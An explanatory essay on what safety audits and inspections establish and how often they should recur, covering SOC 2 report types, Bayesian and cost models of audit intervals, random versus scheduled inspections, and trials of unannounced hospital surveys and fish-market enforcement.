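# Does One Good Safety Audit Show That an Organisation Stays Safe, and How Often Should Audits Recur?

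## What a favourable audit or inspection claims

A safety audit is an examination of how an organisation controls the dangers in its work. The auditors are not responsible for that work, and they judge what they find against criteria set beforehand. Hospitals, airlines, food factories and care homes all undergo audits or inspections, and outside assessors have begun to examine the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. The visit usually lasts days, but patients, customers and governments rely on the result for months or years.

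Suppose two inspectors from a public regulator spend two days at a care home in March 2023. They watch a medicine round, read the staff rota, talk to residents and rate the home "good". In March 2025 another team finds the home unsafe because two carers cover forty residents at night and several residents have gone without prescribed drugs. Read narrowly, the 2023 inspectors claimed that the home met the regulator's standard on those two days in the matters they looked at. A daughter who chose the home for her father in September 2024 took "good" to describe the home as it was then. Her reading needs an extra premise, that a home which is good one March is usually still good eighteen months later. That premise may be true, but it is a claim about how care homes change, and inspecting one home once does not test it.

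### Audits, inspections, ratings and certificates

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to find out how far it meets specified requirements. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so an auditor has nothing to measure against where nobody has stated the need. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* adds that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit.

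That condition still allows a company's own staff to do the audit, if they come from another department. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) class such internal audits as "first party", a customer's audit of its supplier as "second party", and certification and statutory audits as "third party". A consultant the company hires and controls still counts as first party under the ISO/IEC definitions. The guidelines also allow very different criteria: a statute, a published standard, or policies that the organisation wrote for itself. So two companies can each announce a clean audit when one has met legal requirements and the other has met only its own policies, which may be modest.

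For a care home, an inspection is an examination by or for a public regulator, usually on site, to check compliance or judge quality. ISO/IEC define inspection more broadly, without requiring a regulator, but they distinguish two kinds of judgement that any inspector makes. The first is whether something meets a detailed requirement, such as a rule that every fire door must close. The second is whether it meets a general requirement, such as treating residents with dignity, which requires professional judgement. Competent inspectors may well disagree about whether residents are treated with dignity, though they should agree about whether a fire door closes.

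A rating is the published grade that sums all this up, and it leaves out detail, so "good" could mean that the inspectors found the home solid throughout, or excellent by day and barely adequate at night. A certificate is a statement by an independent third party that an organisation has shown that it meets the requirements. ISO/IEC note that this statement alone carries no legal guarantee. They also define suspension, withdrawal and expiry, as well as "surveillance", the systematic repetition of checks that keeps a certificate valid. Certifiers therefore already treat a pass as needing upkeep. A grade on a care home's website may have no such provisions behind it and may simply stand until the next visit.

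### A date or a stretch of time

A point-in-time finding is a conclusion about how things stood on the dates of the examination. A period finding is a conclusion about whether controls worked throughout a stated period, based on records and samples from that period. (A control is any routine meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a second signature or a locked cupboard.) SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports can give either kind of finding. For these reports, accountants follow standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine how companies that provide services to other companies protect their systems and data. A Type 1 report gives a point-in-time finding on the design of the controls. A Type 2 report gives a period finding that covers both the design of the controls and whether they operated.

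METR is a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance concluded that the controls on METR's testing platform "were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025". This conclusion held only if the controls were operating effectively on that date and Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, was running its share of them. The firm gave no opinion on whether the controls were operating effectively and did not examine Amazon's share.

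For example, METR says it reviews staff access to its systems every quarter. A Type 1 auditor asks whether a quarterly review is a suitable control and whether METR has set one up. A Type 2 auditor would also look at evidence from the period the report covers, and might find that somebody had skipped a quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the Type 1 check as a snapshot in which the assessor takes one employee who has left and confirms that the company revoked that person's access and recorded it. Handling one leaver correctly is decent evidence that a procedure exists, but weak evidence that the company handled the other leavers correctly that year.

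A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), so a reader can see how thorough the testing was. The period covered varies widely. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from an accounting firm, gives twelve months as the common period and six to eighteen as the range. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) covers a full year, while Windsor Group AG's *SOC 2 Report* (2026), also Type 2, covers three months, from 20 February to 20 May. A control that a company performs once a year could easily fall outside such a short period.

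Even an audit opinion that covers a full year has an end date. IBM's *SOC 3 Report Relevant to the Security and Availability Criteria* (2026), a related form of report, contains PwC's opinion that IBM had effective controls over its cloud infrastructure from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. PwC also warned against projecting that conclusion into the future, since conditions may change and compliance "may deteriorate". Insight Assurance gave METR's readers almost the same warning, which is standard in such reports. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed American companies, requires such a warning in every report on a company's financial controls, under its *AS 2201 ARM Amendment*.

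Auditors also sign their reports after the last day they examined. PwC signed seven weeks later and Insight Assurance four and a half months later. PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls, *AS 2201*, requires auditors to ask management what changed in between. If they later learn of a problem that already existed at the report date, they must consider how it affects their opinion, but a control that first fails after that date is left to the next audit.

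Marks and logos extend an audit's apparent coverage further. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers 1 April to 1 October 2025 and is dated 10 December 2025. An AICPA notice in the report permits use of the SOC logo for twelve months from the report's date. The company may therefore display the logo until December 2026, more than fourteen months after the audited period ended.

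The two sorts of finding overlap somewhat. The PCAOB asks auditors for an opinion on financial controls "as of a point in time", but also expects them to gather evidence that the controls had been working for a sufficient period before that date. A finding about one day can therefore rest on months of records or on an afternoon's visit, and the date on the report doesn't show which.

### Notice, paper and practice

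An organisation is told the date of an announced inspection in advance. It can also predict an unannounced inspection if the regulator comes at the same time each year, such as every March. Notice helps inspectors get more done in a two-day visit, because the right people are present and the files are ready. But it also allows window-dressing, a temporary improvement that an organisation makes because it expects an inspection or is in the middle of one.

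Auditors can check documents or practice, and the PCAOB's definitions show why the choice matters. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would fail even if everyone followed it. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so. If the care home's medicines policy is faultless but the carer on the night shift has had no training in it, an inspector who only reads the policy will miss the lack of training.

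The PCAOB also bars auditors from inferring that a control works because their other tests found no errors in the accounts. They have to test the control itself. The same reasoning applies to safety, since a home may have no recorded medicine errors either because its staff are careful or because they do not record errors.

### Why a pass and a later failure can both be real

Four explanations fit the home's two inspections. The simplest is a false pass, meaning that the home was already unsafe in March 2023 and the inspectors missed it. Inspectors see only a sample, and these two watched one of the roughly one thousand medicine rounds the home runs in a year. People may also have hidden things from them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At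 the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. Brundage and his co-authors concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Or the manager may have brought in extra carers just for the two days of the inspection. The inspectors' description would then be accurate, but only of the staffing arranged for their visit.

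The fault may instead have lain outside the scope, as when the inspectors came in daylight and the trouble was at night. Scope limits are normal and auditors usually state them. Accountants generally perform a SOC 2 examination on a system that provides a service, not on the whole organisation. Insight Assurance left METR's developer sandboxes out of its work. PwC left out the data that IBM's customers store, and also IBM's cloud services for the US government, except for the physical security of two data centres. A customer who hears only that a supplier "passed" does not learn about these limits. The customer may then make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of a part.

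Finally, the home may have been sound in 2023 and deteriorated since, for example because a good manager left and the owner cut the night shift. An organisation's deterioration rate is the chance per unit of time that it goes from sound to unsafe, and this rate surely differs between a care home, a bridge authority and a software company. Brundage and colleagues think AI developers change fast enough that an accurate conclusion may mislead in some respects "within days or weeks", because the companies keep altering their models and the software around them. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to retire the finding when an assumption no longer holds.

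More frequent audits are a dependable remedy only for deterioration. They may not stop a home from declining, but they shorten the time its residents live with the decline before anyone outside notices. They help against a false pass only if the first team missed the fault by bad luck, since a second team may well catch it. If the method cannot detect the fault, because inspectors read the training log and never watch the night carer, repeat visits will produce the same result, and a deeper examination is needed. A manager who knows the dates can stage good practice for any number of visits, at least until staging it takes more effort than running the home properly. Unannounced visits should do more to expose this, and so should records from weeks when nobody was visiting. Auditors will not find a fault outside the audit's scope, however often they return, until someone widens the scope.

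The 2025 failure alone is not enough to tell which of the four explanations is right, because all four leave the same two entries on the regulator's website. Telling them apart takes dated evidence from before and between the visits. If old rotas show two carers on nights in February 2023, five during the week of the inspection and two again in April, the home raised its staffing only for the inspection. If the number fell from five to two in the summer of 2024, the home deteriorated later. Without such records, people tend to choose the explanation that suits them, and a regulator has an obvious reason to prefer that the home deteriorated after its inspectors left.

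The daughter's mistake, if it was one, raises two questions. How much can we conclude from one pass about the day of the visit and the months that follow? And what should decide the audit interval, the time between full audits: a fixed calendar, the deterioration rate, the harm a fault does before anyone finds it, or an event such as a change of management?

Mathematical models can be used to calculate an audit interval from a deterioration rate, but the rate has to come from elsewhere. Experiments can isolate the effect of surprise or frequency, but only in the places and months the experimenters chose. Records from between visits, data on whether ratings lasted, case reports and the schedules of older industries all come from real organisations, where the four explanations are mixed together. Each kind of evidence is therefore needed to check what another leaves uncertain.

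## How quickly a pass loses its value: models of inspection timing

The daughter in the care-home example chose a home in September 2024 based on a "good" rating from March 2023. The chance that the home was safe when she chose it depends on how common safe homes are, how often inspectors pass unsafe ones, and how fast safe homes deteriorate. The figures that follow are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe any real regulator.

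### From a pass to a probability

Imagine 1,000 homes, of which 800 are sound and 200 unsafe. Inspectors pass 95% of the sound homes, which makes 760 passes, and 40% of the unsafe ones, which makes 80 false passes. So 840 homes hold a pass, and 760 of them are sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does the same sum with proportions:

P(sound, given a pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 0.905

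The pass raises the probability that a home is sound only from 80% to about 90%, because most homes were sound to begin with and unsafe ones pass fairly often. A fail would change the estimate more. Of the 160 homes that fail, 120 are unsafe, so a fail raises the probability that a home is unsafe from 20% to 75%.

Now suppose that the deterioration rate is 0.2 a year and that a home which becomes unsafe stays unsafe. At a constant rate of 0.2, a fraction e^(−0.2t) of the sound homes are still sound after t years, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying by the 0.905 from the day of the inspection gives:

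- after one year, 0.905 × e^(−0.2) = 0.905 × 0.819 ≈ 0.74
- after four years, 0.905 × e^(−0.8) = 0.905 × 0.449 ≈ 0.41

The daughter chose after eighteen months, when the figure was 0.905 × e^(−0.3), or about 67%. On these numbers the home was probably still sound, but she ran a one-in-three risk that it was not. Other deterioration rates give very different answers from the same pass:

| Deterioration rate per year | Day of the pass | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 4 years |
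|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 86% | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 33% | 2% |

Deterioration limits the benefit of a better audit. If inspectors passed only 10% of unsafe homes instead of 40%, a pass would mean a 97% chance that the home was sound on the day of inspection. At a deterioration rate of 0.2 a year, that chance would fall in about four and a half months to the level the less accurate audit gave at the start.

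Managers do fix problems, so suppose that unsafe homes recover at a rate of 0.8 a year while sound ones still deteriorate at 0.2. The share of sound homes then settles at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, and the probability that a home is sound after a pass moves towards that figure. It is about 84% after one year and 80% after four. By then the old pass is no cause for alarm, but it gives the daughter no more reason to trust this home than any other. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) builds the same drift into a model of enforcement, in which an inspector's belief returns to the long-run average once she stops looking.

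Repeated passes help, but how much depends on why audits make mistakes. A second pass on the same day raises the probability that the organisation is safe from 90% to about 96% if the two teams' errors are independent, but adds nothing if both teams use a method that cannot detect the fault. With independent errors, yearly visits and no recovery, the probability falls to 74% before the second visit, and a second pass brings it back to 87%. After many yearly passes, it cycles between about 84% just after each visit and 69% just before the next.

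Under this simple calculation, a home therefore looks slightly worse after its tenth pass in a row than after its first, because all homes are treated as equally prone to deteriorate. Real homes differ, and one that has passed ten times is probably among the stable ones. A long record is worth more than the calculation suggests, mainly because it is evidence about the home's deterioration rate.

### The interval that costs least

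A regulator that knows the deterioration rate can work out when to audit again. Let c be the cost of one audit, T the audit interval in years, r the deterioration rate, and h the harm an unsafe organisation does per year until somebody notices. Assume for now that an audit detects every failure and that the organisation fixes it immediately.

Audits then cost c/T a year. The chance of a failure during any one interval is about rT. A failure is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it runs for T/2 before the next audit and does hT/2 of harm. Expected harm per interval is rT × hT/2, and dividing by T gives hrT/2 a year. The total is:

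yearly cost ≈ c/T + hrT/2

Lengthening the interval shrinks the audit bill and increases the harm. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + hr/2 = 0, and so:

T = √(2c / (hr))

If an audit costs 1 unit and an undetected failure causes 50 units of harm a year, a deterioration rate of 0.1 gives T = √(2/5) ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A rate of 1 gives T = √(2/50) = 0.2 years, or about 2.4 months. At the best interval, the regulator's spending on audits equals its remaining losses from undetected failures. Each is about 1.6 units a year at the lower rate and 5 at the higher rate.

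Because of the square root, an organisation that deteriorates ten times as fast needs audits only about three times as often. The square root also limits the effect of errors in the estimated deterioration rate. A regulator that misjudges the rate by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two and pays 25% more than necessary. Even a tenfold error costs only about 74% more. A rough estimate of the rate, which is usually the best available, is therefore good enough to set a sensible interval. Errors in h have the same limited effect, but for rare disasters an estimate of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

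Maintenance engineers use the same quantities. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) balances the costs of inspection, replacement parts and downtime, meaning the time between a hidden failure and the next inspection. It calculates the expected downtime in full instead of using the T/2 shortcut. For a constant deterioration rate r, the full calculation gives an undetected time of T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r in each interval. The shortcut is close to this when rT is small, overstating the harm by about 2% at the 7.6-month interval and 7% at the 2.4-month one. With yearly audits and a rate of 1 per year, the shortcut gives an undetected time of half a year, while the full calculation gives 0.37 of a year.

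The shortcut formula also fails when audits are expensive, because it gives an interval even where no audit is worth its cost. On the full calculation, regular audits are never worth their cost if c is greater than h/r. A repaired organisation stays sound for 1/r years on average, so an audit can avert at most h/r of harm in that time. The formula also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate. If a second year of neglect does more harm than the first, the best interval is shorter than the formula gives.

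### Audits that miss things

Suppose next that an audit detects an existing failure only with probability d, and that each new audit is a fresh chance. The first audit after a failure comes T/2 later on average. The number of audits needed to find the failure averages 1/d, so there are 1/d − 1 further intervals to wait. The mean undetected time is:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With perfect detection this is T/2, as before. The inspectors in the care-home example pass 40% of unsafe homes, so d is 0.6. Under yearly visits, a failure therefore lasts fourteen months on average, compared with six months with perfect detection. Substituting this longer duration into the cost formula gives T = √(c / (hr(1/d − 1/2))). For c = 1, h = 50 and r = 0.1, the best interval shortens from 7.6 months to about 5.

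In the formula, raising d from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the mean undetected time by almost half, nearly as much as auditing twice as often would. A regulator should therefore be willing to pay almost twice as much for the more thorough audit.

This calculation overstates the time spent unsafe when failures come faster than auditors can find them. With r = 1, yearly audits and d = 0.2, it gives an impossible 4.5 unsafe years per year. The real figure is about 82% of the time, because an organisation that is already unsafe cannot fail again until somebody repairs it. The formula also does not account for false alarms, and in the example 5% of sound homes fail their inspection.

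Assuming that each audit has a fresh chance of finding a fault causes the largest error, though. If half of all faults are obvious and every audit finds them, while the other half are obscure and an audit finds them one time in five, the average detection rate is still 0.6. But the obvious faults last half an interval on average and the obscure ones four and a half. The overall average is 2.5 intervals, more than double the 1.17 that the formula gives for d = 0.6. An overall detection rate can therefore look respectable even when auditors are worst at finding the faults that last longest.

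### Letting the findings set the next date

A fixed interval does not depend on what the auditors found last time. Castro and Landesa (2024), in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, model a structure in which cracks appear at random and grow, with each new crack speeding up the others. After every inspection they shorten the basic interval by a constant factor for each crack, then shorten it again in proportion to how near the deepest crack is to the depth that requires replacement. They also set a minimum interval to allow time to prepare a visit. In another invented example, if the basic interval is twelve months, the factor is 0.8, and inspectors find two cracks with the deeper one halfway to the limit, the next visit comes after 12 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 3.8 months. Castro and Landesa assume perfect inspections, so their rule would set too long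 an interval if inspectors missed a crack.

Public regulators try to do something similar with less to measure. Kosmas and Ergun (2023), in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities*, model drug plants that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. In the model, the agency gains in each period that a plant keeps running, loses a little if the plant closes unexpectedly for maintenance, and loses a lot if manufacturing fails. They prove that the agency need only decide in each period whether to inspect now or wait one more period. The longer it has been since the last inspection, the more that decision depends on how bad a disruption would be.

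American law once required an inspection at least every two years. A 2012 act replaced that fixed minimum with scheduling based on a risk score. The score includes the time since the last inspection and the plant's record but, according to Kosmas and Ergun, omits the effect a disruption would have on public health. In terms of the square-root formula, the agency estimates r and ignores h. Kosmas and Ergun also describe a harm that the formula omits, which is that strict enforcement can push a plant with thin profits to close and so cause the shortage that inspectors were trying to prevent.

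Scheduling by risk has a further weakness, because inspectors only learn about the places they visit. Che and colleagues consider an inspector who tracks the probability that conditions are dangerous and stops checking whenever it is too low for a visit to be worthwhile in the short term. She then fails to notice when conditions worsen, and the researchers find that in the long run she does no better than an inspector who ignores all past data. Under the best policy, she keeps up partial monitoring even when conditions look safe, at just the level that offsets the natural drift in her estimate of the danger. This supports occasionally visiting organisations with excellent records, even when a risk score ranks them lowest.

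### When the organisation reacts to the schedule

A corroding pipe deteriorates at the same pace regardless of when it is inspected, but a care-home manager may behave differently when an inspection is near. If so, the timing of visits affects safety itself as well as the regulator's knowledge of it.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models the resulting trade-off. A firm's quality is either high or low. Effort makes quality more likely to rise and less likely to fall, but chance plays a part even when the firm does its best. Effort is costly to the firm, which earns money in proportion to its reputation, defined as the public's current belief about its quality. An inspection reveals the true quality, and the regulator publishes the result but imposes no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule in advance and wants the firm to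 make full effort all the time.

A manager's effort today is rewarded only if an inspection comes while its effects still last. To keep her working, the next visit must therefore always be close enough, on average, to make effort worthwhile. With fixed dates, her motive is weakest the day after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. The interval must be short enough to keep her working even then, which gives her more motive than she needs for the rest of the cycle. If visits come at random at a constant rate, her motive is the same every day, so the regulator can inspect just often enough to keep her working.

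Random inspections can keep a firm working with far fewer visits than fixed ones. Varas and colleagues illustrate their results with a discount rate of 0.1, a rate of change in quality of 1 and an effort cost of 0.2. If time is in years, fixed inspections must then come at least every sixteen and a half months under their formulas, while random inspections need to come only once every 3.2 years on average, which is fewer than half as many visits. This result assumes that the manager calculates correctly and knows the rate of visits. Field trials of random enforcement test it more directly.

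Random visits are a poor way to gather information, however. Just after an inspection the regulator knows the firm's quality, and it would learn almost nothing from a second visit the following week. Its uncertainty grows with time and then levels off, so a regulator that mainly wants information should wait until there is something to learn. Fixed intervals are best if the firm needs no encouragement to make an effort. If the regulator has no direct use for the information and inspects only to keep up the firm's effort, random visits at a constant rate are best.

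Most regulators want both, and Varas and colleagues prove that the best schedule for them begins with a holiday, a fixed period after each inspection in which the firm gets no visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random, regardless of how long they have been waiting. With the figures above and a holiday of half a year, it would have to inspect about 21% of firms as the holiday ends and then visit the rest at random at a rate of 0.31 a year. The schedule is purely random if there is no holiday, and purely fixed if the regulator inspects every firm when the holiday ends.

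If the information from inspections has some direct value to the regulator, fixed dates are better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator will inspect often enough for that information to keep the firm working at quality anyway. Random dates are better when inspections are expensive, when effort costs the firm a great deal, or when quality changes very quickly. In the last case, a firm that knows the date can improve just before it and relapse just after.

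The three economists acknowledge what their model leaves out. It has no fines, and they expect that modest ones would shift the balance towards fixed dates. It considers only schedules that secure full effort at all times, though they suspect that after some bad results a regulator might do better to give up on the firm, which would be much like revoking its licence. They also assume that inspections are always right, which is plainly not true of the audits in the care-home example.

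Economic theorists have solved another version of the problem, in which inspectors look for traces of past neglect. A worker decides at each moment whether to do the job properly. The inspector commits to a schedule and ends the contract if she finds evidence of neglect. She wants the cheapest schedule that keeps him working. The project can also end by itself, either in a success that comes sooner if he works or in a breakdown that comes sooner if he neglects the job. The best schedule depends on the kind of job.

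Inspections at regular intervals are cheapest when work does more to bring success than to prevent breakdowns, as in a start-up. Random inspections at a constant rate are cheapest when work mainly prevents breakdowns, as with a guard at a nuclear plant or a bank managing its risks. Where the two effects are equal, both schedules cost the same. A guard who neglects his job may lose it because of a breakdown before a distant inspection takes place, so that inspection deters him less. With a random schedule, there is always some chance that the inspector will come tomorrow. An entrepreneur who slacks off delays success and prolongs the project, so she is more likely to still be there when a fixed inspection date arrives. In numerical examples, random inspections cost about a quarter less than the best fixed schedule for a maintenance job and nearly twice as much for an innovation job.

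Safety work is mostly maintenance in this sense, which would seem to favour surprise visits if an inspection always found past neglect. If neglect only sometimes leaves a trace, a visit soon after another will probably find nothing new, which is a reason to space visits out. Regular intervals then remain cheapest even for maintenance, unless neglect steeply raises the risk of a breakdown. In that case, the best schedule again has a period without visits followed by random ones, much like the schedule that Varas and colleagues derived in a different way.

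The best timing also depends on whether an organisation can hide earlier lapses before a visit. If it can do so quickly by behaving well just beforehand, random visits are best. A care home can bring in extra night staff at a day's notice, but it would struggle to recreate a year of medicine records. On this reasoning, inspectors should check staffing without notice but could read the records by appointment.

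In some models, inspections on fixed dates encourage compliance at least as well as random ones. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study an organisation that can report its own lapses. Compliance comes and goes at random times that depend on effort, and the regulator can verify it only through costly inspections. They show that the regulator can achieve the greatest possible compliance by inspecting on fixed dates in regular cycles, which it suspends while the organisation admits to a problem. A regulator has less need for surprise inspections when the organisation promptly reports its own failures.

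How well inspections deter violations also depends on what the organisation knows. Che and his colleagues add to their model a large population that decides whether to break the rules. The inspector cannot commit to keep inspecting, but because she needs fresh data, she checks more than the immediate risk would justify, and this reduces the rate of infractions. The benefit disappears if the people being inspected can see the same detection records she sees, because they can then work out how closely she is watching at any moment.

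### Dates in the open and thin evidence

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, test what happens when an organisation knows the exact audit dates. They simulate the European Union's regulation of AI systems and large online platforms, where companies repeatedly report on themselves. In the simulation, a company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. The auditor chooses which rounds to check and compares the reported figure with the true one in those rounds.

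There are five audit policies:

- a single audit at a set round
- an audit every third round
- four audits on rounds drawn at random
- an audit every third round that also flags any report based on fewer than 500 people
- two scheduled audits, with checks on every later round once the auditor has seen a suspicious gap

The company can try five reporting tricks against these policies. It can report old figures, add a constant 0.05 to the true figure, or pick the most flattering of five estimates. It can also inflate the figure while basing the report on fewer people, or inflate it only in rounds that nobody will check.

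If a company adds 0.05 in every round, the auditor catches it after an average of 1.3 rounds with random audits, 2 with regular audits and 5 with the single audit. The other fixed-rhythm policy, which has the 500-person minimum, also takes 2 rounds, and the escalating policy takes 4. Escalation starts slowly but compensates by halving the amount of misreporting that falls in unaudited rounds, compared with regular audits.

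Burnat and Davidson prove that a company can evade detection under any fixed audit timetable if its misstatement is moderate and the auditor uses an ordinary statistical test. If some rounds have no audit, the company can misstate its figures only in those rounds. If every round is audited, it can base its reports on small samples, because the test allows for more sampling error when the sample is small. When the true figure is near 0.5, the auditor accepts an error of about 0.03 in a report on 1,000 people and nearly 0.10 in a report on 100. The auditor would therefore catch a misstatement of 0.05 in the larger sample but miss it in the smaller one.

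In the simulation, regular, random, single and escalating audits all missed the company that shrank its sample, so more audits of the same kind would not expose this trick. Only the policy that required a minimum sample caught the company, after 2 rounds, but it would also flag an honest company that had few people to report on.

The company that cheated only in unaudited rounds beat all five policies when it knew the audit dates. The random schedule failed because the auditor disclosed the dates after drawing them, and the escalating policy failed because its scheduled audits found nothing suspicious and so triggered no others. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates private and tested two kinds of company that did not know them. The auditor caught both kinds in all thirty runs. The company that cheated in every round lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and the one that guessed the dates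 and behaved honestly in the rounds it had guessed lasted 2.1.

Keeping the audit dates secret meant that a cheating company was caught quickly instead of always escaping detection. Secrecy did not reduce misreporting by the company that cheated throughout, because nothing in the simulation makes a company stop once it is caught. The company that guessed the dates misreported about a third less in unaudited rounds, because it reported honestly when it wrongly expected an audit. The simulation also compares secrecy with full knowledge of the dates, whereas a real organisation on a predictable schedule usually has only a fair idea of them. How far such an organisation relaxes between visits would have to be measured.

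Burnat and Davidson ran their simulation on synthetic data and did not fit it to any real firm. They chose a misstatement of 0.05 and a tenfold drop in sample size because those values trigger the tricks. The simulated companies have no profits, penalties or reputations, so they do not weigh whether cheating is worthwhile. The auditor always knows the true figure in the rounds it checks. The experiments can therefore show that a particular trick defeats a particular schedule, but not how often real companies try it.

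## Controlled experiments on surprise, frequency and auditor independence

A regulator's records are poor evidence of whether surprise visits work. Inspectors tend to arrive without notice at places they already suspect, so surprise visits would find more faults even if notice made no difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the type of visit at random, so that the groups differ, on average, only in how they were inspected. Few regulators have agreed to such trials.

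### Surprise visits to hospitals and nursing homes

Danish public hospitals used to know in advance the dates of their accreditation surveys, in which outside surveyors check a hospital against national standards. Doctors complained that preparing for the surveys took time away from patients, and critics of announced surveys elsewhere suspected hospitals of staging good practice. The Danish accreditation institute therefore funded a trial, which Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*. They invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 agreed. They randomly assigned 12 of these to an unannounced survey and 11 to an announced one.

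The researchers told every hospital the date of a meeting at which surveyors would present their findings, and let managers assume that the survey would take place in the two days before it. The surveyors came on those days in the announced group, but about three months earlier at the other hospitals. A doctor and a nurse spent two days checking departments against 113 indicators. The researchers expected 5% of checks to fall short of "consistent implementation" in announced surveys and 10% in unannounced ones.

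The surveyors found shortfalls in 4.0% of checks at hospitals given surprise surveys and 3.5% at the others. After adjustment for the mix of indicators, the difference was 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.5 points more non-compliance under surprise to 1.3 points less. Six standards critical to patient safety also showed no clear difference.

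This is good evidence against the doubling that the researchers expected, but weaker evidence that surprise makes no difference, because the starting figure was so low. If announced surveys find shortfalls in 3.5% of checks, an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean that surprise visits find about 70% more problems, and the data do not rule that out. Outright failures, the worst grade, made up 1.35% of checks at hospitals surveyed without notice and 0.94% at the others. That difference could easily be chance, since one bad hospital can produce many failures, but it is in the direction the researchers predicted.

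The trial also had less statistical power than one might expect from its 16,202 checks. Checks in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so 700 checks in one hospital provide less information about hospitals in general than 700 spread over many. Ehlers and colleagues planned for a correlation of 0.01 within hospitals, which would have given them a 98% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The correlation turned out to be 0.11, so the real chance was lower, and the confidence interval is a better guide to the trial's precision.

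Lack of stakes is a more serious limit. The researchers had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some may have deliberately done nothing, though they could not confirm rumours of this. If the announced hospitals did not prepare, both groups showed the surveyors an ordinary week and the trial did not test window-dressing. The "surprised" hospitals also knew that a survey was coming, but had the wrong date.

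The hospitals were also volunteers. Seven declined, probably because their next full accreditation survey fell just after the trial. The trial therefore lost some of the hospitals that had the most reason to be preparing for an accreditation survey.

Nobody measured compliance independently of the surveyors. Surveyors from the same pool of nine assessed both groups, using the same checklist and with two days for each survey. They would have missed any fault this method could not detect, whether or not the survey was announced. The trial therefore cannot show whether announced and unannounced surveys both catch nearly everything or both miss the same faults.

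There is little other evidence on notice in health care. Ehlers and colleagues found only one earlier empirical comparison, a pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes, which suggested that more organisations would fall below the pass mark if surveyors came at short notice. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) found three relevant articles in a search of the scientific literature, then compared the two kinds of inspection in Dutch nursing homes, which inspectors visited first without notice and later by appointment.

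The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents were receiving and placed less of a burden on the homes. Announced visits worked better for judging the organisation and whether it had the preconditions for good care. This difference is plausible, since a home given notice can have the right people and files ready, while an inspector who arrives unannounced sees whatever care is under way.

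But Klerks and colleagues did not randomise, and the visits always came in the same order. A home could fix the problems found on the first visit, which would make the later visit look less revealing. Inspectors could also return knowing where to look, which would have the opposite effect. The study cannot separate these influences, so its mixed findings are best read as a sensible hypothesis with some support.

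### Predictable and frequent visits to fish markets

Unlike the Danish hospitals, which each had one survey with nothing at stake, fish vendors in Chile faced repeated visits and a fine of 200 US dollars, about two weeks' earnings. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) persuaded the national fisheries agency to choose at random which vendors its inspectors would visit during the 2015 ban and how they would conduct the visits.

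Vendors in Chile travel in groups, called circuits, between street markets on fixed weekdays. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and left 23 without. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 on days that varied from week to week. Both groups included circuits visited once a week (49 in total) and circuits visited more often (34 in total). The inspectors didn't know about the study and went where the agency sent them.

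To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, trained to pose as ordinary customers, to try to buy hake. The shoppers did not know which markets had inspections. On about 900 visits to stalls, they found that some vendors kept the hake hidden in a cooler and sold it to anyone who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed that it was frozen stock, caught legally in August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who claimed this.

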